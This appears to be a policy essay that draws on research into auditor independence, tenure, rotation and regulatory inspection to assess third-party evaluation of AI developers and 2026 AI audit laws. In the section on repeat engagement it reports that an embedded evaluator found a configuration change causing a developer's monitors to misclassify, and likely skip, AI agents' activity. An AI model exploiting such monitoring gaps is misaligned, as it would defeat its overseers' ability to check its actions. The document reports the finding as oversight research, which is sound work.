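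Studies that find no effect can also miss a serious problem if it affects few companies, a possibility that *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises. Suppose that 9% of 2,400 struggling companies deserve a warning, and that auditors withhold half of the warnings deserved by the 5% that pay the highest fees. A researcher studying the 600 highest-paying companies would find about 49 warnings instead of 54, a difference that chance could easily produce.

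*Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) used a third measure, restatements, which are a company's corrections to accounts it has already published. A restatement is better evidence of a bad audit than unusual accruals, because the company has admitted its accounts were wrong. But restatements include only errors that somebody later found and corrected.

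The researchers also obtained fees for each type of service from 1995 to 2000, which public disclosures did not provide. Companies that paid their auditors more for designing financial systems or for internal auditing were not significantly more likely to restate their accounts, although Congress banned both services. There was some link between restatements and fees for a category of unspecified services. Companies that paid more for tax services, which Congress allowed, were less likely to restate their accounts. This may be because auditors learn useful things from tax work, or simply because companies that are careful about their taxes keep better accounts.

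Consulting can also make audits worse even when auditors do the client no favours. *Shifting Fees and Increasing Restatements*, from Notre Dame Business, describes a study of 561 audit offices from 2004 to 2013, after the bans. When audit fees fell, offices concentrated more on selling other services, and their clients had to correct their accounts more often. The auditors may have been distracted, or may have done less work for less money, as auditors in Gujarat did. Either would lower *d*, and a ban on auditors checking their own work would not fix it.

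Overall, the evidence doesn't support the claim that consulting fees routinely corrupt audits, but it also doesn't rule out serious harm in a few cases, possibly including Enron.

### Clients that matter most to an office

If dependence makes auditors lenient, they should be most lenient with their largest clients. A large accounting firm depends little on any one client, but the local office that signs the audit report may depend heavily on one. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) tested this with 6,747 American companies and the 499 offices that audited them in 1996.

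They found the opposite. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, those that made up more of an office's business were slightly more likely to receive a going-concern warning. An extra ten percentage points of the office's business raised the odds by about 13%, though a result this strong would appear by chance about 6% of the time. In a broader sample, clients that made up more of an office's business also had smaller discretionary accruals, which suggests that auditors gave them less freedom to adjust profits. This effect was small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

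The measure of client importance has a serious weakness. Fees were not yet public, so Reynolds and Francis used the logarithm of each client's sales, which greatly shrinks the differences between companies. A client with $10 billion in sales counts as less than twice as important as one with $10 million. The measure therefore depends mostly on the number of clients an office has. In an office with a hundred typical clients, even Enron would have counted for less than 2% of the business. The results held when the researchers left out the smallest offices, but they provide little evidence about whether an auditor can stand up to a very large client.

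Still, auditors have good reason to be stricter with large clients. In the terms used for Gujarat, a larger client raises *B*, the business at stake, but also *L*, the loss if someone exposes a false report, because more investors can sue over larger losses. Reynolds and Francis point out that a claim for just 10% of General Motors' market value would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any of the big accounting firms. A larger client also raises *p*, the chance of exposure, because more people study its accounts.

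A local office can also lose business when its deficient audits are exposed. Reynolds and Francis cite earlier research showing that offices whose audits the SEC had found deficient lost more business than the firm's other offices.

The effect of public scrutiny may not last. Earlier research had found that in 2001 auditors were no more likely to warn about clients they depended on for fees than about other clients, but that in 2003, soon after the scandals, they were more likely to. *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity…* (Kao, Li and Zhang) followed the pattern to 2011 and found that it had largely disappeared after 2003. The auditors had probably been reacting to the attention on their profession.

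Fear of lawsuits can't fully explain why high fees don't seem to make auditors more lenient. Research on private Norwegian companies, whose auditors have much less reason to fear being sued, also found no sign that high fees made auditors less likely to issue warnings. Professional habits may also matter.

Some of the researchers whose findings favour the auditors had ties to the profession. Francis held a chair named after the accounting firm KPMG and sent his paper to the SEC while it was considering limits on consulting. Palmrose held a PricewaterhouseCoopers chair and criticized the SEC's rule. These ties are a reason to want others to repeat the work, though they don't make the results wrong, and DeFond and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

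Dependence on a client gives an auditor a motive to be lenient, but legal liability and the risk to its reputation can offset that motive. They did not at Andersen, even though the firm had far more to lose than Enron's fees. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents, and it stopped auditing public companies in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The partners who wanted to keep Enron as a client would have felt the loss of its fees immediately, while the risk to the firm was distant and shared with thousands of colleagues.

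### Liability and reputation in AI evaluation

AI evaluators have much less reason than auditors to fear lawsuits. The law requires public companies to have audits, and investors can measure their losses by the fall in the share price. Someone harmed by a model that METR had judged low-risk would probably struggle to show that they had relied on METR's report, or that better work would have prevented the harm. A small nonprofit also has little money to pay damages, and after a catastrophe a lawsuit might come too late to matter.

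More liability would not necessarily make evaluations more informative. If evaluators could be sued for missing a danger but not for a false alarm, they would have a reason to warn about every model, so readers would learn little from the warnings. Some evaluators might stop examining the most dangerous capabilities. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith auditing if auditors follow established best practices and the protection doesn't leave a gap in liability.

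Reputation is probably a stronger restraint, since evaluators have little else to offer. But bankruptcies and restatements regularly expose bad audits, while few comparable events expose bad AI evaluations. Evaluators also work under intense public attention now. If Kao and her co-authors are right about auditors, evaluators whose strictness depends on that attention may become less strict if it fades.

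Reynolds and Francis cite an Australian auditing standard that suggests an office should not regularly get more than 15% of its fees from one client. An evaluator whose fees came equally from six developers would depend on each of them for more than that share.

Accounting's rule against checking one's own work would be easier to borrow. An organisation that helps a developer design a monitor or write a safety policy should not later judge whether it is adequate, even if it helped for free. Few people have the skills to do either job, though, so a strict rule could exclude some of the best evaluators. Where the same organisation has to do both, readers should at least be told, and they should give less weight to its approval of its own work than to its criticism.

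## Repeat engagement: experience against familiarity

AI evaluators keep returning to the same few developers. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports at least three times in 2026, and it now has evaluators embedded in the company. Readers might trust METR's next review more because it knows Anthropic well, though they might also worry that it has become too used to the company.

Experience should raise the detection probability, *d*. An assessor who comes back already knows how the client's systems fit together, whom to ask and what went wrong last time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the three weeks one METR evaluator spent at Anthropic in March 2026. The evaluator found that changing one setting made Anthropic's software misclassify the activity of its AI agents, so Anthropic's monitors would probably not check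 that activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Familiarity can lower both *d* and the reporting probability, *r*. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, suggest that returning auditors concentrate on the areas they looked at before and gradually come to see things as the client's managers do. An assessor may also become attached to its earlier conclusions. If it gave a clean report last year and now finds a problem that existed then, reporting the problem means admitting its earlier mistake.

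### Weak audits in the early years

Accounting researchers call the length of an auditor's relationship with a client its tenure. Several studies found that audits were worst near the start of the relationship, although critics of long tenure had expected the longest relationships to produce the worst audits.

Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, compared clients of the six largest accounting firms, matched by industry and size. On two measures, accounts were lower in quality when the auditor had served for two or three years than when it had served for four to eight. The researchers found no decline at nine years or more. Carcello and Nagy (2004) compared companies cited for fraudulent reporting between 1990 and 2001 with a matched group and with the wider population of companies. Fraud was more likely in the auditor's first three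 years, but not when the auditor had served for a long time.

Early audits may be worse because new auditors don't yet know the client well enough to catch its mistakes and tricks. Companies in trouble also change auditors more often. Casterella (2018) notes that companies that switch are more often involved in fraud and more likely to hire auditors with less expertise. A new auditor may therefore start with an unusually bad client, and its early audits would then look poor even if it were as good as the previous auditor. Long relationships bias the comparison the other way, since a company and an auditor that have stayed together for nine years have probably had few serious disputes.

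When Arthur Andersen collapsed, its clients had to find new auditors, including clients that were not in trouble themselves. Casterella describes a study that found the quality of these companies' earnings improved after the change. This counts against the idea that a new auditor always does worse. However, the companies were leaving a disgraced firm at a time of intense public attention to accounting, so they might have produced better accounts even with an auditor who had known them for years.

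### Compulsory changes of audit firm

Italy provides a better test because its law made healthy companies as well as troubled ones change their audit firm after three terms of three years each. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that the quality of audited earnings was still lower in the first three years after a change than later. This is the strongest evidence that new auditors miss things, since troubled companies' habit of switching can't explain it. The new firms also offered a discount at first, then charged unusually high fees that more than made up for it.

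Another Italian study found a benefit in the rule. According to Zanella, in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*, the accounting researchers Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found that audits were best in the third and final term, after which the client could not reappoint the firm. They think auditors were more lenient in the first two terms because they wanted to keep the client. In the notation used for Gujarat, the business at stake, *B*, fell sharply in the final term. But the auditor also knew the client best by then, so learning could explain some or all of the improvement.

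If the researchers are right, the Italian rule helped by setting a fixed end date, and the change of firm was a drawback. A single nine-year term that the client could neither renew nor cut short might then work better than three three-year terms, because the auditor would never have to worry about reappointment.

The European Union and the United States set different rules on changing auditors. Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical evidence*, explains that European regulators required companies to change both their audit firm and the partner, the senior accountant who leads the audit. The EU's 2014 rules limit a firm to ten years by default, although member states can allow longer. Changing both should bring in a new perspective more often, but it also gives auditors less reason to learn about a client they will soon lose.

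American law requires audit partners to rotate, but not audit firms. Lennox explains in *Auditor tenure and rotation* that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit step aside at least every five years. Congress had also considered requiring firms to rotate, and asked its research agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to study the idea. GAO described the central dispute as whether a long relationship and the desire to keep the client compromise a firm's independence. It concluded that mandatory firm rotation might not be the most efficient remedy, because changing firms is expensive and the new firm lacks the old one's knowledge.

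The American audit regulator raised the idea of mandatory auditor rotation again in 2011, then shelved it in 2013. Weaver's *The Debate Continues Over Mandatory Auditor Rotation* reports that auditors, public companies and corporate directors opposed it almost unanimously. Weaver is itself an accounting firm, and the opponents all stood to lose, since auditors would have given up clients and companies would have paid for the change. Still, the Italian results on quality and cost mostly support their position.

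A review published by ICAS, the professional body for Scottish chartered accountants, found the evidence on compulsory firm rotation inconclusive. There was some evidence that rotation makes auditors look more independent, but little that it improves their audits. Investors who trust an audit more after a change of firm may be doing so when the auditor knows least about the company.

### The firm and the person

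An accounting firm can audit a company for twenty years while the people doing the work change several times. A study of how long firms serve their clients may therefore miss what happens when one partner works with the same finance director for a decade.

*Audit partner tenure and audit quality* (Carey and Simnett, 2006) used Australian records that identified individual partners, from a period before Australia made partners rotate. It found that partners who had served a struggling client for a long time were less likely to add a going-concern warning to its accounts. This looks like leniency, and nothing similar appears in the studies of firms. It could also reflect knowledge of the client, because a partner who has watched a company survive three bad years may be right to expect it to survive a fourth.

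Other evidence on partners suggests the opposite. *Does increased Audit Partner Tenure reduce Audit Quality?* found that small clients had lower discretionary accruals once the same partner had served them for more than seven years, which suggests that the partners had become less willing to accept aggressive accounting. For large clients, the partner's tenure made no difference. According to the study, its results agree with earlier work on audit firms, including that of Johnson and colleagues and of Myers, Myers and Omer (2003), who found that earnings quality generally rose the longer a firm had served.

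Some studies of compulsory partner rotation have found better audits, some worse audits and some no change. In a recent review, *Auditor rotation*, Cameran and Pettinicchio (2026) conclude that forcing companies to change audit firms has limited or negative effects on audit quality, and that changing partners may be a more balanced solution.

The case for changing partners instead of firms rests more on limiting disruption than on any proven benefit. The new partner takes over the files and a team that knows the client, so less knowledge is lost than when a new firm takes over. But the new partner may not want to expose a colleague's mistakes, while a rival firm would have no such loyalty and might even gain from exposing them.

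### Inspectors who come back

Inspections provide clearer evidence about individuals, because the organisations that carry them out record who made each visit.

Multinational brands hire auditing firms to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. Short and colleagues studied 16,795 of these audits, conducted by one large firm at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory and allowed for how many times the firm had audited it, since factories tend to fix problems over time. The firm assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending familiar auditors to factories that were about to improve.

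When at least one member of the team had audited the factory before, the team reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of the average 6.5. Familiarity with a factory seemed to matter about half as much as who paid for the audit, since teams reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand did.

General experience had a larger effect, in the opposite direction. The researchers estimated that a team whose longest-serving member had spent five years at the auditing firm reported roughly a quarter more violations than a team of new recruits. Auditors seem to get better at finding problems as they visit more factories, but slightly worse when they return to the same one. Managers at several auditing firms told the researchers that sending the same people back could make an audit quicker and cheaper, and few worried about it.

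A factory that knows what a particular auditor looks for may fix those things and neglect others. A new auditor would then find more problems without being any stricter, so the 4% might not reflect leniency.

Inspectors can also pay less attention the second time. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied restaurant inspections in Florida and allowed for differences in how strict inspectors are. A new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, and the researchers think closer attention was the likely reason. Inattention lowers *d* even if the inspector hasn't become friendly with the people being inspected.

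It is hard to know how many of the extra violations mattered. Short and colleagues cite earlier research that describes new government inspectors as nit-picking because they lack the confidence to judge which violations are dangerous. A newcomer who writes up every missing label would look more thorough than a veteran who correctly ignores missing labels.

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, avoided this problem by looking at what happened after inspections. They matched 4,767 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants over seven years with 2,863 product recalls. Ball told *Today's Medical Developments* that recalls are a more objective measure than violations because recalls are hard to manipulate and a fall in violations might only mean that a plant has improved.

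An FDA investigator's findings on a first visit to a medical device plant predicted well whether the plant would later have to recall a product, but they became unreliable as the investigator got to know the plant. Whatever the inspection found, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. One of the researchers suggested in INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) that plants may relax their standards when they know the investigator.

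The figure for third visits is unreliable because the data included only 171 of them, compared with 1,285 second visits and 3,197 first visits. The FDA also didn't assign investigators to plants at random. If it sent the same person back to plants it was already worried about, those plants would have had more recalls anyway.

Even so, rotation looks worth its cost here. The researchers estimated that never sending an investigator to the same plant twice would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, and would cost the FDA an extra $800,000 in travel. At $8,000 per recall prevented, the policy would probably be worthwhile even if the true benefit were a tenth of the estimate. Only avoiding consecutive visits by the same investigator also seemed to solve the problem, and 73% of repeat visits were consecutive.

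These results are less favourable to long relationships than the research on accounting firms, partly because they concern individuals and the work is different. An inspector can check a kitchen or a fire exit without knowing much about the business, so a newcomer loses little, whereas an auditor can take years to understand a large company's accounts. Short and Toffel, in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, reviewed studies from several industries and concluded that monitors tend to be more lenient with firms they have monitored for a long time. This fairly summarises the research on individual inspectors, but studies of whole accounting firms are an important exception.

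### A handful of evaluators and a handful of developers

An evaluator who has never dealt with a developer can run an established set of tests on its new model nearly as well as one who has. Experience with the developer matters more for judging whether its internal monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. METR found a flaw at Anthropic while doing this second kind of work, and most newcomers would have missed it.

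An evaluator's first clean report on a developer's internal practices is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A third or fourth clean report should be stronger evidence, provided it covers the same practices. But AI developers replace their systems so often that some of what an evaluator learned last year will be out of date. The evaluator's friendships with staff and old opinions of the developer last longer, so the harm from familiarity could outweigh the benefit of experience sooner in AI than in accounting.

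Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work inside developers continuously, to build knowledge of each company's systems and check that fixes still work. They recognise that working there for a long time could threaten an evaluator's independence, and suggest that the evaluator's colleagues outside the developer periodically review the findings. These reviews would take few resources and would help to catch conclusions that are too favourable to the developer. They are less likely to catch a problem that the embedded evaluator never looked for, because the reviewers would be reading that evaluator's account.

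A simple example shows what a change of people can add. Suppose a developer has a flaw that persists until someone finds it. Each evaluator is blind to 30% of possible flaws, however often they return. They have a 40% chance of finding any other flaw in their first review of the developer, 60% in their second and 70% in each one after that. The table compares keeping one evaluator for every review with using a new organisation each time, and with having a colleague take over after the third review. A good handover lets the colleague start with a 60% chance.

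| Reviews completed | Same evaluator throughout | New organisation each time | Colleague takes over after the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 3 | 65% | 63% | 65% |
| 4 | 68% | 73% | 80% |
| 6 | 70% | 86% | 89% |

A single evaluator does well at first, then stops making progress because the only problems left are the ones they tend to miss. A series of new evaluators does better in the long run, although each knows little about the developer. Changing the evaluator while keeping the organisation's knowledge works best.

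The numbers are invented, and the last column holds only if the colleague has different blind spots. If two METR evaluators learned the same methods and overlook the same things, the 89% falls back to 70%, and the developer might as well have kept the first evaluator. Organisations that rotate their staff should choose people who would approach the work differently. Many people in the field also know one another socially, so a new evaluator may already know the developer's staff.

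Making developers change evaluation organisations would be much harder. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), an early proposal for regulating AI audits, suggested that an oversight board could decide whether to require auditor rotation. But a developer that had to drop METR might find that the replacement was less capable or was already advising the developer on its safeguards. With so few qualified evaluators, developers would also soon have to return to ones they had used before. The case for such a rule would be stronger if the field grew.

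Adding an organisation would often be better than replacing one. Brundage and colleagues propose that a high-assurance audit have a lead auditor who stays for several years and many subcontractors who contribute throughout. The lead auditor could keep the accumulated knowledge while the subcontractors changed. This works only if the subcontractors can publish their disagreements with the lead auditor, since a subcontractor that wants more work has a reason to please it.

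A staff shortage can weaken a rotation rule even when the rule applies only to individuals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022) says an inspector could stay at one plant for no more than seven years, one of several rules meant to protect inspectors' objectivity. In September 2025, NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) raised the limit to ten years because the agency was still struggling to fill the posts. Hanson (2025) supported the change in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, arguing that moving inspectors at least every seven years made it harder to recruit and keep them. The comments don't discuss how three more years might affect an inspector's judgement. An organisation like METR, with far fewer people to choose from, would face the same pressure much sooner.

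The NRC also uses protections that don't require inspectors to leave their posts. It discourages inspectors from attending social events with plant employees and makes them disclose any earlier relationship with plant staff. Its inspection manual requires each inspector to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site "to enhance objectivity" (NRC, 2026). A new inspector typically overlaps with the old one for about three months. An AI evaluator based at one developer could likewise spend part of each year working at another, if the two companies agreed on how to protect their secrets. The factory audits suggest this would also improve the evaluator's skills.

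Evaluators could name the people who did each assessment and state how often they had assessed that developer before. Carey and Simnett could study the effects of familiarity only because the Australian records identified individual audit partners. Without similar information about AI evaluations, readers can see that METR has assessed Anthropic more than once, but not whether the same people did the work each time.

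## Checking the assessors: government inspection, audit oversight and AI law

An assessor that depends on a client, or knows it too well, may miss or play down the client's problems. A government can respond by sending its own inspectors, who don't need the client's business, or by leaving the work to private assessors and checking how well they do it. The AI laws that American states passed in 2026 rely on private assessors but include few provisions for checking them.

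### Government inspectors

California's workplace safety agency used to randomly choose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 workplaces that the agency randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no sign that it reduced jobs or sales.

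Random selection matters because agencies often inspect a workplace just after an accident or a complaint. Injuries there would probably fall anyway, since a more normal year usually follows an unusually bad one. But the study measures only the effect of inspectors who can impose fines. It doesn't show what share of the hazards they found, or whether private inspectors with the same powers would have done worse.

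Extra government inspections achieved much less in Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues describe a second experiment with the state's pollution board, in which doubling the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants raised compliance only slightly. Within that group, the extra visits were assigned at random, whereas the board normally decides where to send inspectors.

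The researchers attribute this to random visits finding fewer extreme polluters than the board's own visits did. When the board chose which plants to visit, it visited half of them less than once a year, but could visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that the visits the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. This fits the first Gujarat study, in which the board seldom imposed severe penalties on moderate polluters, so visiting them had little effect.

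Discretion seems to have been mostly useful here, although inspectors could have used it to spare their friends. There are so few AI developers that a government can visit them all, but it still has to decide which models, safeguards and internal systems to examine. Inspectors who can follow their suspicions will probably find more than inspectors with a fixed checklist. Some random checks would still be worthwhile, because developers can't prepare for them and the results show how common problems are.

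Public inspectors also differ in how strict they are, even when they apply the same rules. Many American banks have a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns examining them on a schedule set by law and rate their soundness on the same scale. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) compared the two supervisors' ratings of the same banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who then partly reversed the downgrades by upgrading more often. The fixed schedule rules out the explanation that federal examiners saw the banks at worse times.

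The leniency appears to have done harm, since more banks failed and fewer repaid government assistance where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones. The researchers attributed the difference between examiners partly to state examiners' greater concern for the local economy and partly to their resources. They found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks.

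An inspector can therefore be lenient without wanting anything from the company. Governments that hope AI will bring growth or military strength may have a similar reason to be lenient with their own developers. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also promotes American industry. When government testers assess a domestic model, a finding that it is dangerous is probably more informative than a finding that it is safe, just as a developer's admission is more informative than its reassurance.

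### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

In the United States, private firms audit public companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects those firms. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the PCAOB after the Enron scandal. Before that, accounting firms reviewed one another. The SEC supervises the PCAOB, a nonprofit corporation funded mostly by compulsory fees on public companies.

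The PCAOB tries to make honesty profitable for auditors by raising the chance that someone catches a bad audit (*p* in the notation used for Gujarat) and the resulting loss (*L*). It doesn't choose or pay auditors, so the business an auditor could lose by being strict (*B*) is as large as before.

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose mostly risky audits, plus some at random, and check whether the auditor's files contain enough evidence to support its opinion. If the evidence is insufficient, the audit appears in Part I.A of a public report on the firm. The share of inspected audits listed there is the firm's deficiency rate. Because inspectors mostly choose risky audits, this rate probably overstates how common bad audits are.

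In its latest report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) lists three deficient audits out of 64 but cautions that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts contain a material error. The auditor may have reached the right answer without doing enough work. In Gujarat, by contrast, the back-checkers measured the pollution again, so they could check whether the auditor's answer was right. Inspecting files works well for finding tests that an auditor skipped, but poorly for detecting that a client deceived an auditor who did everything properly.

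The law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on each inspection of a public-company auditor. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), no other American regulator with inspection powers has this duty. But the reports don't name the companies whose audits were deficient, so investors can't tell whether the accounts they rely on were affected. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls also stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

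### Do inspected auditors do better work?

Some foreign governments long refused to let the PCAOB inspect their accounting firms, even firms that audited companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection issued going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls more often, and their clients showed fewer signs of earnings management. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began.

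Countries that admit American inspectors may differ in other ways from those that don't, but this explanation is less likely because there was no earlier difference between them. The study also suggests that auditors respond to the possibility of inspection as well as to criticism after an inspection.

In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), DeFond and Lennox examined how auditors respond to a bad inspection report. As well as auditing the accounts, auditors of larger American companies give an opinion on the client's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud. When inspectors found more deficiencies in an audit firm's work on controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions. It issued more of them to clients whose accounts contained errors, and who therefore deserved them, so the increase does not seem to be just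 caution. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that the auditors were doing more work.

*Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2020) found that non-US companies raised more external finance and invested more after the PCAOB inspected their auditors. Investors evidently trusted the companies' accounts more, but that doesn't prove the audits had improved, because an inspection could reassure investors even if the audits stayed the same.

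Together, these studies are fairly strong evidence that private assessors do better work when someone inspects them, even if their clients still choose and pay them. This is encouraging for AI evaluation, because it may be easier to set up an inspector than to stop developers from choosing their evaluators.

### A sudden fall in deficiencies

The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. Their combined deficiency rate has changed a lot since 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and Flook, in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*:

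| Year of inspection | Big Four deficiency rate |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The PCAOB published the 2025 results in August 2026. Deloitte and EY each had a rate of 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%. The next two firms, BDO at 34% and Grant Thornton at 33%, did far worse. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB put the rate at 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023.

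Chance can't plausibly explain the Big Four's improvement. CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the odds of a random fall this large between 2024 and 2025 at one in 14,000, and calculates that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. Either the firms improved very quickly or the PCAOB became more lenient.

There is reason to suspect the PCAOB of leniency. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. Enforcement also slowed. The board completed 28 actions over audits in 2025 before its chair left in July, and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

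Audit firms see a draft of their PCAOB inspection report and can ask the board to change it, then appeal to the SEC, all in secret. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that the PCAOB gave all four reports the same date in 2025 but spread their dates over nine weeks in 2026. It suggests, as speculation, that some firms persuaded the board to drop findings. Audit regulators elsewhere did not see a similar improvement. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose slightly worldwide in 2025.

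But the new members joined the board only in 2026, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog, so they were not in charge during the 2025 inspections. The acting chair had already reported in 2025 that preliminary results were better. Inspectors also still criticized a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton, and Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that they found problems in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms.

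Some of the improvement is probably real, but nobody outside the PCAOB can tell how much. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) describes how PCAOB staff reported better audits across a broad range of firms in October 2026. That report can't settle how much of the improvement is real, because the PCAOB's own reliability is in doubt.

The PCAOB is still operating, and Demetrios Logothetis became its chairman in February 2026. He has set out plans to revamp its inspections, according to *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026).

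### What AI laws require

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that in July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

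The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's safety section, which requires it to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow the plan, and report on new models. The plan must cover specified subjects, such as cybersecurity and the use of models inside the company, but the developer sets its own thresholds for danger. An auditor could therefore truthfully certify that a developer had followed an undemanding plan, so compliance would be weak evidence of safety, as it was with Boeing.

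The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. These rules stop crude bribery, but a dissatisfied developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. New York's garages were lenient even though the state fixed their prices. The Act requires the auditor to disclose conflicts of interest but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, has no list of banned services.

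The Act is stronger on access and publication. Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, without redactions. The developer must publish their report within 30 days of receiving it, which makes an unfavorable report hard to hide. The report must also name the people who worked on the audit, so readers could see when the same people return year after year.

The developer can redact the published report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as long as it describes and justifies what it removed. The copy it must send to state officials is redacted too. A developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. The same penalties apply to materially false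 or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Penalties for false safety reports would make self-assessment more credible, and the law partly provides them.

Auditors must be competent and follow generally accepted auditing standards, but no agency licenses them or inspects their work. Detailed standards for auditing AI safety don't exist yet, so it would be difficult to prove that an auditor had failed to meet these requirements.

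California will officially recognise AI evaluators but will not require their use. Under SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The text published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until January 2028 to write the criteria. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example for a conflict of interest or misleading reports. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

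Under California's SB 813, a company that wants an assessment can choose its evaluator and pay it market rates, with a fee that does not depend on the result. Designated evaluators must report to the state every year on their methods and funding. But the bill does not require the agency to re-examine any of their assessments, so the agency may learn of poor work only when someone complains.

Companies have some reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the court can consider an audit that follows the recognised standards, although the audit isn't conclusive evidence. The incentive could have an unwelcome side effect, because a company that buys an audit to protect itself in court wants a clean report, much as an issuer wants a high credit rating.

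Connecticut is trying something similar on a smaller scale. Kalkar and colleagues describe a pilot, passed in May 2026, that lets the state approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems against state standards. Participation is voluntary, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Because the state writes the standards, readers could learn more from an assessment there than from an Illinois audit of a developer's own plan.

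The strictest American proposal is the federal FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026. Under the bill, organisations licensed through the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers every six months, and CAISI would develop evaluation standards. A separate discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This protection would encourage cautious organisations to enter the field, but a careless evaluator would risk little except its licence or reputation.

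Kalkar and colleagues also describe a draft bill Anthropic floated to Congress that suggested government action only when an evaluation finds an imminent catastrophic risk. A high threshold protects developers from arbitrary intervention. But if regulators act only on extreme findings, as in Gujarat, developers have little reason to worry about findings that are bad but not extreme.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case,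 it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

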